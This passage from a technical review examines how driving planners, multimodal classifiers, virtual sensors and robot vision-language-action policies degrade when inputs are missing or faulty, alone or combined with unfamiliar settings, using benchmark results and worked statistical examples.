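| Self-play planner | Learned model | 67 | 42 | Distelzweig and colleagues |
| PDM-Closed with self-play planner | Learned model proposes if the rules fail | 92 | 43 | Distelzweig and colleagues |
| FlowDrive | Learned model | 85 | 37 | Le Large and colleagues |
| Mosaic | Rules choose between two planners | 94 | 54 | Le Large and colleagues |
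| LAD | Learned model | 78 | 40 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| RAD | Rules | 92 | 72 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| RAD-LAD | Rules choose among RAD's and LAD's paths | 92 | 74 | Ghosh and colleagues |

Every hybrid scored at least slightly higher than its parts on interPlan, but RAD gained far more from better rules than from adding a learned partner. One scene is worth up to 1.25 points, so RAD-LAD's two-point lead over RAD could come from two scenes. Small differences between papers are even less informative. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports 57.25 for its learned planner and 52.90 for an older one, Diffusion Planner. Le Large and colleagues and Distelzweig and colleagues put Diffusion Planner at about 25, so the tests evidently weren't run in the same way.

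In Mosaic, adding a second planner improved the driving score, but the reduction in collisions came from the written safety check. On Val14, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* each caused 25 collisions with their original checks. With Mosaic's stricter check, PDM-Closed caused 17, FlowDrive* caused 15, and the two combined caused 16. Without any check, the combination caused 40.

PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive* in 0.37%. Both failed together in 0.12% of steps, about 70 times as often as the roughly 0.0017% expected if their failures were independent. Some moments are hard for any planner, and the check also applies the same simple forecast of other vehicles' movements to both.

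Newer hybrid planners leave the more difficult decisions to language models. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes one in which the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets the speed and a language model decides every two seconds whether to change lanes or follow a traffic officer's instructions.

### What perfect perception hides

In nuPlan, the planner receives a detailed map and the true position of every object, although the recordings contain a few false detections. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that real cars may not have such good information. This kind of test would not reproduce errors like the Tempe car's changing labels for one pedestrian. The simulated cars also cannot ask a remote assistant for help, so a stop counts as final even if a person could resolve it in a minute.

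*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested hand-written planners with imperfect perception. UniAD, a learned driving system, detects objects in camera images, predicts their movements and plans a path. The study kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner with each of 16 textbook methods. In a simulator that generates realistic camera images, nine of the 16 scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner.

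The gain was largest with stationary cars, which the best hand-written planner hit in 13 of 80 scenes and UniAD's planner hit in 31. There was no gain when another car steered directly at the vehicle. The hand-written planner relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not predict the turn. The experiment doesn't show that hand-written planners are better in general, because a newer learned system scored 44.9 in the same scenes. The score also ignored driving direction, so planners could use the oncoming lane without a penalty.

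*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) randomly removed detected traffic elements such as lights, added false ones and distorted their distances, and found that performance declined gradually. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) found that a nuPlan system handled complex scenes better when the planner received the system's uncertainty about what it had detected.

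None of the interPlan tests above combined a rare scene with a lost sensor. If the detector missed the crashed cars, PDM-Closed could accelerate towards its target speed, because the (s*/s)² term in the IDM formula vanishes when no vehicle is detected ahead. The emergency stop wouldn't help, because it depends on the same detections. But the car would also hit an ordinary stationary car that it failed to detect, so the missing input could be just as dangerous without the rare scene.

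## Classifiers that lose a sensor in an unfamiliar setting

The interPlan tests never combined a rare scene with a lost sensor, but researchers can do this fairly easily with multimodal classifiers, which choose a label using several kinds of input, or *modalities*, such as video, sound and text. Researchers can train a classifier in some settings, test it in another, and delete only the sound or the video from the test recordings. How much the loss matters depends on why the input is missing, whether the data mark it as missing, and how much information the remaining inputs provide in the new setting.

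### Why values go missing

Statisticians usually distinguish three mechanisms, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. The delivery robot's range sensor could lose its reading in any of these ways:

- *Missing completely at random.* The loss has nothing to do with any of the data. For example, a cable works loose by chance.
- *Missing at random.* The loss depends only on values that the system still has. The sensor might cut out in cold weather while the robot continues to record the temperature.
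- *Missing not at random.* The loss depends on the missing value itself. An ultrasonic sensor, for instance, may return nothing when an object is too close to it.

If a robot's distance sensor returns no reading because a cable is loose, the robot can reasonably impute a typical reading. If cold caused the failure, it should use readings from other cold days. But if the sensor failed because an object is too close, every reading the robot has stored came from something further away. It might fill in 8 metres when a wall is 5 centimetres ahead, and collecting more readings wouldn't correct the error. The designers would have to know how the sensor fails, and could then program the robot to stop when a reading is missing.

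The way values go missing can also change after training while the underlying facts stay the same. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) call this *missingness shift* in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. Their example comes from a regional healthcare provider, where only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a record of vaccination, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium without the hospital being told. If the hospital added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in the patients' health.

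To see how this affects a predictive model, suppose 80% of patients are vaccinated, and serious illness affects 2% of vaccinated patients and 10% of unvaccinated patients. The old form records half of all vaccinations, and the new one records 95%.

| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a vaccination record | 40% | 76% |
| Patients without a record who are vaccinated anyway | 67% | 17% |
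| Serious illness among patients with a record | 2% | 2% |
| Serious illness among patients without a record | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| Serious illness among all patients | 3.6% | 3.6% |

A model trained on the old records would put the risk for a patient without a vaccination record at 4.7%, but under the new form it is 8.7%. This isn't covariate shift, because the same input now goes with a different risk. Nor is it *label shift*, in which outcomes become more or less common but patients with a given outcome look the same as before. Here the overall rate of illness stays at 3.6%, while the share of seriously ill patients who have a vaccination record rises from 22% to 42%.

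This problem arises because a blank can mean either "not vaccinated" or "nobody recorded it". Suppose the hospital entered "unknown" in the second case, and that entries went missing completely at random. Patients marked "unknown" would then have a 3.6% risk under both forms, and the new form would only reduce their number. Zhou and colleagues prove that missingness shift reduces to covariate shift if missing entries are marked and go missing either completely at random or in a way that depends only on values that are always recorded.

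If missing entries are unmarked, a model that was optimal in training can do arbitrarily worse than predicting the average for everyone. Zhou and colleagues found a correction for entries missing completely at random. Developers generally can't tell from the records alone how many entries are missing, but they need only the ratio between the recorded rates, which is 76/40 = 1.9 in the invented hospital. For linear models, a simple formula then gives the best predictor for the new records, without any new outcome data. The correction assumes that only the record-keeping changed. A successful vaccination campaign could also multiply the recorded rate by 1.9, and the formula would then correct for a change in record-keeping that hadn't happened.

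### A harmless shift that becomes harmful

Even a clearly marked missing value can cause trouble if the inputs relate to each other differently in a new setting. Suppose a system has to estimate Y = X₁ + X₂ from two sensors, one for each term. In training,

X₂ = X₁ + e

where X₁ and e are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. If X₂ is missing, the system imputes X₁, its best guess, and predicts 2X₁. In the unfamiliar setting the relation reverses to X₂ = −X₁ + e.

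1. *X₂ missing, familiar relation.* The true value is 2X₁ + e and the prediction is 2X₁. The error is e, so the mean squared error is 1.
2. *X₂ present, reversed relation.* The system adds two correct readings and makes no error.
3. *X₂ missing, reversed relation.* The true value is X₁ − X₁ + e = e, but the system still predicts 2X₁. The error is 2X₁ − e, with a mean square of 4 + 1 = 5.

| Mean squared error | X₂ present | X₂ missing |
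|---|---|---|
| Familiar relation | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed relation | 0 | 5 |

The reversal alone adds no error, so adding the two separate errors would predict a compound error of 1, but the actual error is 5. A system that ignored both sensors and always answered 0 would do better in the reversed setting, with an error of 1.

While both readings are present, the reversal is only a harmless covariate shift, because Y is still their sum. Without X₂, the system depends on the relation between Y and X₁, so the reversal becomes a concept shift. The average Y for a given X₁ used to be 2X₁ and is now 0.

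An unfamiliar setting does not always have this effect. If the new relation is X₂ = cX₁ + e, the error with X₂ missing is (1 − c)² + 1, which is 5 for c = −1 but 1.01 for c = 0.9. If e also varies less in the new setting, the error may fall below 1.

Losing a sensor can also reduce error. Suppose the relation is the familiar one but the second sensor reads three units too high. Every prediction is then three units too high, so the mean squared error is 9. If the sensor stops working and the system imputes X₁ instead, the error falls to 1. Even under the reversed relation, losing this sensor would reduce the error from 9 to 5.

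### Removing video or sound in an unseen domain

Experiments on real recordings have found both patterns. In May 2026, Dong, Li and colleagues introduced MMDG-Bench, a benchmark that tests multimodal models in *domains*, or settings, absent from their training (*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*). They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and compared nine methods. One was ordinary training, which minimises errors on all the training examples, and the other eight added techniques meant to help in new domains.

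Many of their tests with damaged inputs used 3,381 clips of humans, animals and cartoon characters doing seven actions, such as sleeping, swimming or opening a door. Each network learned from two of the three groups and was tested on the third. The table gives results averaged over the three choices of test group.

| Condition in the unseen domain | Accuracy with ordinary training | Change across the nine methods, in percentage points |
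|---|---|---|
| Video and sound intact | 68.9% | – |
| Wind noise added to the sound | 68.2% | +0.1 to −4.2 |
| Video out of focus | 60.1% | −8.0 to −12.8 |
| Sound removed | 67.1% | −0.3 to −3.2 |
| Video removed | 28.5% | −36.5 to −43.9 |

Random guessing among seven actions would score about 14%, so a network without video retained only a little of its ability. A network trained on sound alone, with a stronger audio model, also scored 28.5%, which suggests that sound carries little information about these actions in a new domain. This is a simpler explanation for the failure than that the networks had learned to rely on video and neglect the sound.

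Losing an input helped in some cases, though the averages hide this. When networks trained on animals and cartoons had to classify human actions, removing the sound improved accuracy for eight of the nine methods. With ordinary training, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 78.9%. The sound was probably misleading in the new setting.

Dong and colleagues found a clearer example in sentiment analysis. They trained models on English-language video reviews and tested whether the models could tell positive from negative clips in Chinese. Removing the text raised accuracy for eight of the nine methods and left it unchanged for the other. Removing the sound lowered accuracy for all nine, by up to 30 points.

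The effect of a missing input can also differ between models that do the same job. In another test, networks diagnosed motor faults from vibration and sound while the motors ran at a speed that wasn't in the training data. Removing the sound raised one method's accuracy from 56% to 68%. The method that was most accurate with both inputs fell furthest without sound, from 63% to 16%, which is about what random guessing among the six conditions would give.

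### The test that is missing

Losing the video clearly hurts performance in an unseen domain, but these results don't show whether it hurts more there than in a familiar one. To find out, researchers would have to test the same classifier with the input present and missing, in both familiar and unfamiliar settings. MMDG-Bench removes inputs only in unseen domains, but it includes networks trained directly on the target domain, which give a rough figure for one of the two familiar cases.

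| Accuracy on the action clips | Video and sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain | 92.8% | Not tested |
| Unseen domain | 68.9% | 28.5% |

The change of domain cuts accuracy from 92.8% to 68.9%, which is 74% of its original value. Accuracy with sound alone in the unfamiliar domain is 28.5%, so if losing the video has an independent effect, accuracy with sound alone in the familiar domain should be about 28.5/0.74, or 38%. A higher figure would mean that the two problems together do more damage than the product baseline predicts, and a lower figure would mean less.

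None of the studies reported here covers all four cases. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested corrupted inputs and missing inputs separately in *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts*. They describe an earlier method, SuMi, as designed for mixtures of the two. Sawada and Kasahara's robot experiments come closer to the right design because they repeat each trial under single and combined disturbances.

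"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define in general. CLIP, an image model trained on pictures from the web, identified 91% of the human, animal and cartoon actions without any training on these clips, whereas the best of the nine methods identified 71%. CLIP's training pictures presumably included such styles. On close-up video of people working in kitchens, the best general model that Dong and colleagues tried scored only 40%, while a model trained in the ordinary way on other kitchens scored 60%.

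A network that recognised an unfamiliar clip could at least trigger a fallback, but the networks in MMDG-Bench were poor at recognising unfamiliar clips. Dong and colleagues mixed kitchen clips with the action clips and measured how often a network's score ranked the kitchen clip as less familiar in a random pair containing one of each. The nine methods averaged between 55% and 62%, where chance is 50%. When the action clips were cartoons, which the networks were supposed to handle, all nine methods did worse than chance because they tended to rate the cartoons as less familiar than the kitchen clips.

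### Wrong readings and absent ones

MuViS-C, a benchmark from September 2026, covers sensor faults in more detail. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested *virtual sensors*, which are programs that estimate a number instead of choosing a label. Each one uses readings from ordinary sensors to calculate something that is hard to measure directly, such as a tyre's temperature or a battery's charge. The nine datasets had between 6 and 33 input channels.

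The researchers applied ten kinds of fault at 20 levels of severity. The faults included a constant offset, a slow drift, random noise, clipped peaks and a reading stuck at one value. For each model, at least one fault made its predictions no better than always predicting the average. For example, an offset on one of six wristband channels badly distorted a heart-rate estimate.

Each test disturbed only one sensor. This lets researchers measure how much each sensor matters, but real faults often have a common cause, like the ice that blocked several of Flight 447's probes. Brandt and colleagues name correlated faults as the next step for the benchmark. Their tests also didn't combine sensor faults with an unfamiliar setting.

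The table compares some of the models. The first two columns show how far, on average, each model's error was above that of the best model for each dataset. The last column compares each model's error on clean data with its error when one channel is replaced with that channel's average.

| Model | Above the best, clean data | Above the best, faulty data | Rise in error with one channel averaged |
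|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 45% | 20% | 36% |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 30% | 16% | 50% |
| ModernTCN (neural network) | 3% | 40% | 107% |
| Transformer | 33% | 48% | 72% |
| Transformer with adversarial training | 76% | 43% | 28% |
| Transformer with input dropout | 69% | 62% | 3% |
| Transformer pretrained on simulated faults | 60% | 32% | 21% |

ModernTCN was the most accurate on clean data, but its error more than doubled on average under faults. The decision trees were the most robust without special training. One likely reason is that a tree only checks whether a reading is above or below certain thresholds, so an extreme value has no more effect than one just past the last threshold.

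For all nine models in the benchmark, replacing a channel with its average did less harm than leaving it with a constant offset of up to three standard deviations. For the ordinary transformer, an offset multiplied the error by 2.3 on average and replacement by 1.7. The worked example shows the same pattern, since losing the biased sensor reduced the error from 9 to 1.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on VGGSound, a collection of video clips with 309 types of sound. Their basic model classified 17% of clips correctly when crowd noise was mixed into the audio, and 33% when 90% of the clips had no audio. The other 10% of clips were complete, which raises the second figure slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

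### Marking a reading as missing

These results are a good reason to discard bad readings and mark them as missing, so that the system can use a fallback designed for missing readings, but something has to identify the bad readings first. In the worked example, the system could reject X₂ if it differs from X₁ by more than 2. If X₁ and e are both normally distributed, the results are as follows.

| Situation | Mean squared error without the check | With the check |
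|---|---|---|
| Familiar relation, accurate sensor | 0 | 0.3 |
| Familiar relation, sensor reads 3 too high | 9 | 2.0 |
| Reversed relation, accurate sensor | 0 | 4.2 |

The check works well against the fault it was designed for, rejecting 84% of the biased readings. In the reversed setting it rejects 37% of the readings. The rejected readings are all accurate and differ most from what the system would impute, so losing them does nearly as much damage as losing the sensor altogether. Controllers made a similar mistake on the STS-2 shuttle mission when they dismissed the acidity meter, whose readings were unusual because the situation was unusual.

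This kind of check can therefore turn an unanticipated input into a compound failure by itself. Designers could reduce the risk with evidence that doesn't depend on how the inputs usually relate, such as an electrical fault signal from the sensor. Or they could add a third sensor that also measures X₂, although ice or mud might affect both X₂ sensors.

Marking missing entries solves the vaccination problem because only their frequency changes there. It doesn't solve the problem of the reversed relation, since X₂ is always marked as missing in the worked example and the system's error is still 5.

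### Training with inputs missing

A model can learn to cope with missing inputs if developers delete some of them during training, a technique called *modality dropout* or input dropout. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, show why this might be necessary. They compared models trained on text and images with models trained on text alone, in 27 combinations of model design and dataset. In 26 of them, the model trained on both inputs did best when tested with both, the text-only model came second, and the model trained on both but tested without the image came last.

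Training on images had evidently made those models worse at using text alone. Removing the image lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by an average of 4.7 points, with losses ranging from almost nothing to 20. The loss tended to be larger in designs that mix the two inputs more closely. Sui and colleagues propose a repair that edits one layer of the finished model to make it more like a text-only one. The repair needs a trained text-only model as a reference, so a developer could instead switch to that model whenever the image is missing.

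Having a separate fallback model for each combination of working sensors is practical for two sensors, but a system with n sensors has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which at least one works. That is 3 for two sensors and over four million for the 22 channels in one of MuViS-C's racing datasets. Dropout instead trains a single model on many combinations.

In MMDG-Bench, modality dropout barely changed accuracy when both inputs were present, from 68.93% to 68.88%. It raised accuracy by 1.1 points with video alone and 4.1 points with sound alone, but a network without video still scored only 33%. Dropout can train a network to use the sound better, but it can't add information that the sound doesn't contain.

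In MuViS-C, dropout had larger benefits and larger drawbacks. If a detector found the faulty channel and replaced its readings with the channel's average, the error of the transformer trained with dropout rose by only 3% on average, compared with 72% for the ordinary transformer. But the dropout-trained transformer was noticeably less accurate on clean data, and if nothing detected the fault, its errors were larger than the ordinary transformer's. The researchers deleted channels so aggressively during training that, with six sensors, only about one example in 63 included all of them, which may explain much of the loss of accuracy.

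Whether dropout is worthwhile depends on how often sensors fail. For heart rate, the ordinary transformer had a typical error of 6.9 beats a minute with all its sensors and 15.1 with one of them averaged. With dropout, the errors were 12.1 and 13.2. By a rough calculation from the squared errors, a sensor would have to be missing almost two-thirds of the time before dropout reduced the overall error. For tyre temperature, the same calculation gives about 11% of the time. A developer who cares mainly about avoiding very large errors might choose dropout even if sensors fail much less often than this.

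### Elaborate methods and simple ones

Researchers have proposed more complicated ways to handle missing inputs, including networks that reconstruct the absent data. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) reimplemented 19 multimodal methods and compared them with a simple baseline on nine datasets. The baseline encodes each input separately, combines the results, and uses a mask so that the network ignores missing inputs.

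No method reliably beat the baseline. The strongest competitor had an estimated probability of about 30% of beating it by more than one percentage point, the threshold for a meaningful improvement. On a medical dataset of laboratory tests, chest X-rays and heart recordings, the baseline also did about as well as three methods designed for missing data, whatever the share of missing inputs. One of the three, IMDer, took 203 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with about 15 for the baseline.

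Rheude and colleagues attribute many previously reported gains to weak comparisons. None of the studies they surveyed systematically tuned the competing methods' settings or tested whether differences were statistically significant. Their own comparison may also be biased, because they started tuning every method from settings that suited the baseline. Their missing-data test covers only one dataset, from which they deleted inputs at rates also used in training.

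Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unseen domains. On the action clips, the best specialised method beat ordinary training by 2.0 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. Adding a second training domain improved ordinary training by 7.4 points. For motor faults, training on data from three speeds instead of one raised accuracy from 43% to 70%, while the best specialised method added another 8 points. So developers would often gain more by recording data in more places than by adopting a more sophisticated method, if they can guess which places will matter.

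### Adapting the model during use

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a model after deployment using the inputs it receives, without the correct answers. A well-known method, Tent, changes the model so that its predictions become more confident. This can work if most of the predictions are already right, but otherwise it can reinforce the mistakes. Li and colleagues found that Tent reduced average accuracy from 25.6% to 4.5% on VGGSound clips with corrupted audio.

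Other methods handled corrupted inputs better than missing ones. On VGGSound with various shares of the audio or video missing, the model's accuracy averaged 47.6% without adaptation. All nine earlier methods that Li and colleagues tried lowered this average, to between 43.8% and 47.3%. With audio missing from 90% of the clips, one of them cut accuracy from 33% to 18%.

Their own method, AdaPGC, raised the average to 48.1%. It learns from the complete clips in the incoming data how the model's internal representation of one input relates to the representation of both inputs together. When an input is missing, it uses that relation to estimate the combined representation. For two single numbers, the estimate has the form

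estimated X₂ = mean of X₂ + [cov(X₁, X₂) / var(X₁)] × (X₁ − mean of X₁)

where cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises. In the worked example, the covariance is 1 in training and −1 in the reversed setting. A system that updated it from complete examples in the new setting would learn to impute −X₁ instead of X₁. It would then predict 0 when X₂ was missing, and its mean squared error would fall from 5 to 1.

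This kind of adaptation addresses the compound problem directly, but it needs complete examples from the new setting. In all of Li and colleagues' tests, at least 10% of the clips had both inputs. If the sensor failed before the system entered the unfamiliar setting, as when the delivery robot reached the glass with its cable already loose, the system would have no complete examples to learn from and would keep the old relation. AdaPGC's users also have to choose how strongly its estimates influence the final answer. Li and colleagues set this weight ten times as high for corrupted inputs as for missing ones, so a developer who expects both at once has no obvious value to use.

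## Robot policies under several disturbances at once

Unlike a classifier, which stops after one answer, a robot has to keep acting. Each movement changes what its cameras record next, so a small error can grow or correct itself. Researchers have tested this under combined disturbances, mostly with *vision-language-action policies*, which are learned models that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements of a robot arm. Many also use readings of the arm's own position.

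The usual test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks on which many policies now succeed in more than 90% of trials. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that such scores largely reflect movements memorised from the training set. A later benchmark with a similar name, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), describes policies that make the usual grasping movement even after someone has removed the object, but warns that this doesn't prove memorisation. Either way, a high score on the standard tasks reveals little about how a policy performs when conditions change.

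### Six disturbances, alone and together

Sawada and Kasahara built a test called LIBERO-CTRL to find out whether a policy's results under single disturbances predict its results under all of them at once. They chose 10 starting arrangements for each of the 40 tasks, 400 in total. Their six disturbances change the camera's position, the lighting, the arm's starting position, the image quality, how accurately the arm carries out commands, and the wording of the instruction. From each starting arrangement, they ran a policy under each disturbance alone and then under all six together, with the same settings.

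They repeated this at three severities. At the strongest, the camera might move 28 degrees around the table, or the arm might start 21 centimetres from its usual place. The mildest changes were a quarter of that size. The rewordings also had three levels, but these can't be measured on the same scale. The six policies ranged from under a million to 7.5 billion parameters. The main comparison took 62,400 runs, including undisturbed trials. None of the disturbances removes an input completely, so LIBERO-CTRL tests combined distribution shifts rather than missing data.

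The analysis uses three success rates:

- S_indep is the product of the six single success rates, the product baseline extended to six disturbances.
- S_conj is the share of starts from which the policy succeeds in all six single tests.
- S_sim is the success rate with all six disturbances at once.

Subtracting S_conj and adding it back splits the gap between the combined result and the product into two parts:

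S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj)

The difference S_conj − S_indep depends only on the single tests, and is positive if the disturbances tend to cause failures from the same starts and negative if they tend to cause failures from different ones. The difference S_sim − S_conj is the net effect of applying the disturbances together.

Sawada and Kasahara illustrate this with six imaginary trials. Three disturbances do no harm, and each of the other three spoils one trial, a different one each time. The single success rates are therefore 1, 1, 1, 5/6, 5/6 and 5/6, and S_indep is (5/6)³, or 0.58. Three trials survive every single test, so S_conj is 0.50. With everything applied at once, two trials succeed, so S_sim is 0.33. The gap then splits as follows:

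−0.25 = −0.08 − 0.17

The −0.08 arises because the failures occur on different trials. The −0.17 is a net difference of one trial out of six, but different numbers of changed outcomes could produce it. One of the three surviving trials may have failed under the combination, with nothing else changing. Or all three may have failed and two of the others succeeded, so five of the six outcomes changed.

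LIBERO-CTRL therefore counts two kinds of trial separately. An *emergent failure* is a trial that succeeds under each disturbance alone but fails when they are combined. A *compensated success* is a trial that fails under at least one disturbance alone but succeeds when they are combined. The net effect is the rate of compensated successes minus the rate of emergent failures.

Both results could occur because errors can add up or cancel out. Suppose a gripper can tolerate an error of 3 centimetres. If a moved camera makes the arm reach 2 centimetres too far left and an inaccurate motor adds another 2 in the same direction, the arm misses, although it would have succeeded with either error alone. If the camera instead causes an error of 4 centimetres to the left and the motor one of 5 to the right, each alone would make the arm miss, but together they leave an error of only 1 centimetre. Sawada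 and Kasahara's results don't establish whether this happened in their trials.

### How many outcomes changed

The table gives some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals that account for how they might vary with a different set of tasks.

| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Net effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | −1.00 | Includes zero |
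| UniVLA, mild | 16.50% | 12.50% | −4.00 | −10.00 to +2.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.50% | 13.75% | +0.25 | −6.00 to +6.51 |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | −7.00 | −13.50 to −0.50 |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | −11.00 | −19.50 to −2.75 |

For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, the two kinds of change almost exactly cancel, so its combined success rate is practically the same as S_conj even though more than a quarter of the starts changed outcome. A developer who compared only the totals would conclude that the disturbances did not interact.

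Across six policies at three severities, the net effect of combining the disturbances was distinguishable from zero in 10 of 18 results. At medium severity, combining them lowered VLA-JEPA's success by 11 points and π0.5's by 7, but raised SmolVLA's by 5.5. SmolVLA is a much smaller policy.

For five of the six policies, S_conj was higher than S_indep at every severity, so failures overlapped and some starts were difficult under any disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT's net effect at medium severity was also slightly positive, so its combined success rate was higher than the product of its single-disturbance rates, which is the rate expected if the disturbances acted independently.

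Rewording the instruction alone brings the success rate of the sixth policy, PredVLA, close to zero, so further disturbances can hardly lower it. With all six disturbances, it never exceeds 1.2%.

At mild severity, VLA-JEPA failed from 52 of the 400 starts when all six disturbances were present. Of those failures, 39, or 75%, were emergent, which is a little lower than chance would give. The policy had passed all six single tests from 352 starts, or 88%, so if its combined failures had fallen on starts at random, about 46 of the 52 would have been emergent. The single tests had some predictive value. VLA-JEPA failed the combined test from 27% of the starts where it had failed at least one single test, against 11% of the others.

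Chance could also affect the results because VLA-JEPA, π0.5 and SmolVLA include a random element, so the same policy can succeed and then fail from the same start. Sawada and Kasahara repeated all the disturbed trials for these three policies with a different random seed. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75. Four larger net effects persisted, but the smaller ones were less stable. For π0.5 at medium severity, the effect shrank from −7 points to −3, and SmolVLA's gain at the same severity was no longer distinguishable from zero.

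But stable rates don't rule out chance. A hundred coin tosses usually give about 50 heads, although nobody can predict a single toss. To separate interaction from chance, researchers would need to count how many starts change outcome when they run the same condition twice. The problem is smaller for OpenVLA-OFT, which has no random element of this kind.

### Why pairs looked worse than groups of six

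Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, had earlier tested OpenVLA-OFT under all 15 pairs of six kinds of disturbance, with 2,000 trials for each condition. For every pair, the success rate was below the product of the rates under each disturbance alone, by 5 percentage points on average.

| Pair of disturbances | Success under each alone | Product | Success under both |
|---|---|---|---|
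| Background and camera position | 86%, 57% | 49% | 38% |
| Background and image noise | 86%, 72% | 61% | 51% |
| Lighting and camera position | 82%, 57% | 47% | 40% |
| Camera position and arm's starting position | 57%, 39% | 22% | 19% |
| Object layout and lighting | 72%, 82% | 59% | 57% |

OpenVLA-OFT keeps 88% of its undisturbed success rate when only the background changes. But if the camera has also moved, the new background removes a third of the successes that remain after the camera move. Perhaps the policy uses familiar surroundings to infer the camera's position. Twelve of the 15 shortfalls were statistically significant, and allowing for failures in undisturbed trials makes the shortfalls slightly larger.

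This seems to conflict with LIBERO-CTRL, where the same policy did better than the product at medium severity. The disturbances and their sizes differed, but the number of disturbances may also partly explain the conflict. Suppose half the tasks always succeed, and the other half succeed 80% of the time under any disturbance, independently of the others. The average success rate under a single disturbance is 90%. With two disturbances, the true success rate is 82% and the product of the single rates is 81%. With six, the true rate is 63% and the product is 53%. So when tasks differ in difficulty, the product is much easier to beat with six disturbances than with two, even if no disturbance affects another.

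Fei and colleagues didn't link the outcomes of single-disturbance and paired-disturbance trials from the same start, so their shortfalls could include failures that each disturbance causes separately, from different starts, as well as true interactions. LIBERO-CTRL tests six disturbances individually and all together, but none of the 56 combinations in between, so it can't show which disturbances interact.

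### Losing an instruction, a camera or a position reading

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with an empty instruction, and it did about as well as before on the group of tasks that involve picking up a named object. But when they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually picked up the original object. In training, the scene alone had been enough to identify the task, so the policy apparently learned to ignore the words. Removing the instruction seemed harmless only because the test scenes still had their usual goals.

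Losing the cameras was more serious. When every image was black, success fell to nearly zero. When only the main camera's image was black and a camera on the arm's wrist still worked, three policies succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, so the wrist camera partly made up for the loss.

Only some policies depend on the arm's readings of its own position. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced these readings with the previous value or with zero. The table shows four of the seven policies they tested.

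| Policy | Undisturbed | 10% of readings replaced with the previous value | 50% replaced with zero | All replaced with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 68.0% | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 61.0% | 33.5% | 6.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 59.5% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |

TBD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT evidently rely on the readings, while GR00T-N1.7 and π0.5 perform equally well without them. A working sensor could also report a position of zero, so nothing in the input showed that the readings were missing.

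Some of the drop between the first two columns may come from how Chen and colleagues ran the disturbed trials. Even very light image compression cut π0.5's success from 97% to 74.5%, and most other mild disturbances had a similar effect. Comparisons between severities are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the undisturbed rate.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* is a broader test, with 17 policies and 42 kinds of disturbance. Twenty of these begin while the arm is working, and they lowered the policies' success rates by an average of 26.5 points. When the feed from one camera failed for part of a run, π0.5 succeeded in 66% of trials overall, compared with 93% undisturbed. With the same failure, it succeeded in 98% of trials on the tasks of putting an object in a basket, but in only 20% on the long tasks. When frames froze, repeated or dropped out, it succeeded in 89% of trials. A slightly old image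 is usually close to the current scene, whereas a blank one may resemble nothing in the training data.

### Frozen images in a changing scene

One of the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* experiments fills the gap left by the classifier studies by testing an outdated input and a changed situation separately and together. The researchers froze the camera images just before a disturbance would occur, for an eighth of the steps the policy normally needs to finish. They ran each policy with the freeze alone, the disturbance alone, both, and neither.

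The table gives π0.5's success rates for six disturbances. With live images and no disturbance, π0.5 succeeds in 93% of trials. The prediction is the product baseline, corrected for failures in undisturbed trials.

| Disturbance | Frozen images only | Disturbance only | Predicted for both | Actual for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried object drops onto the table | 88% | 65% | 62% | 19% |
| Container moves before the arm reaches it | 91% | 77% | 75% | 64% |
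| Target object moves before the arm grasps it | 87% | 50% | 47% | 41% |
| Camera moves | 86% | 16% | 15% | 39% |
| Camera feed fails | 86% | 66% | 60% | 84% |
| Obstacle appears in the arm's path | 86% | 21% | 19% | 41% |

Dropping the object causes the clearest compound failure. Frozen images alone lower π0.5's success rate by five percentage points, but if the object drops during the freeze, success falls from 65% to 19%. The policy presumably keeps moving towards the destination with an empty gripper and doesn't go back for the object when the images resume. All five policies in this experiment did worse than predicted when the object dropped, although for some the difference was small.

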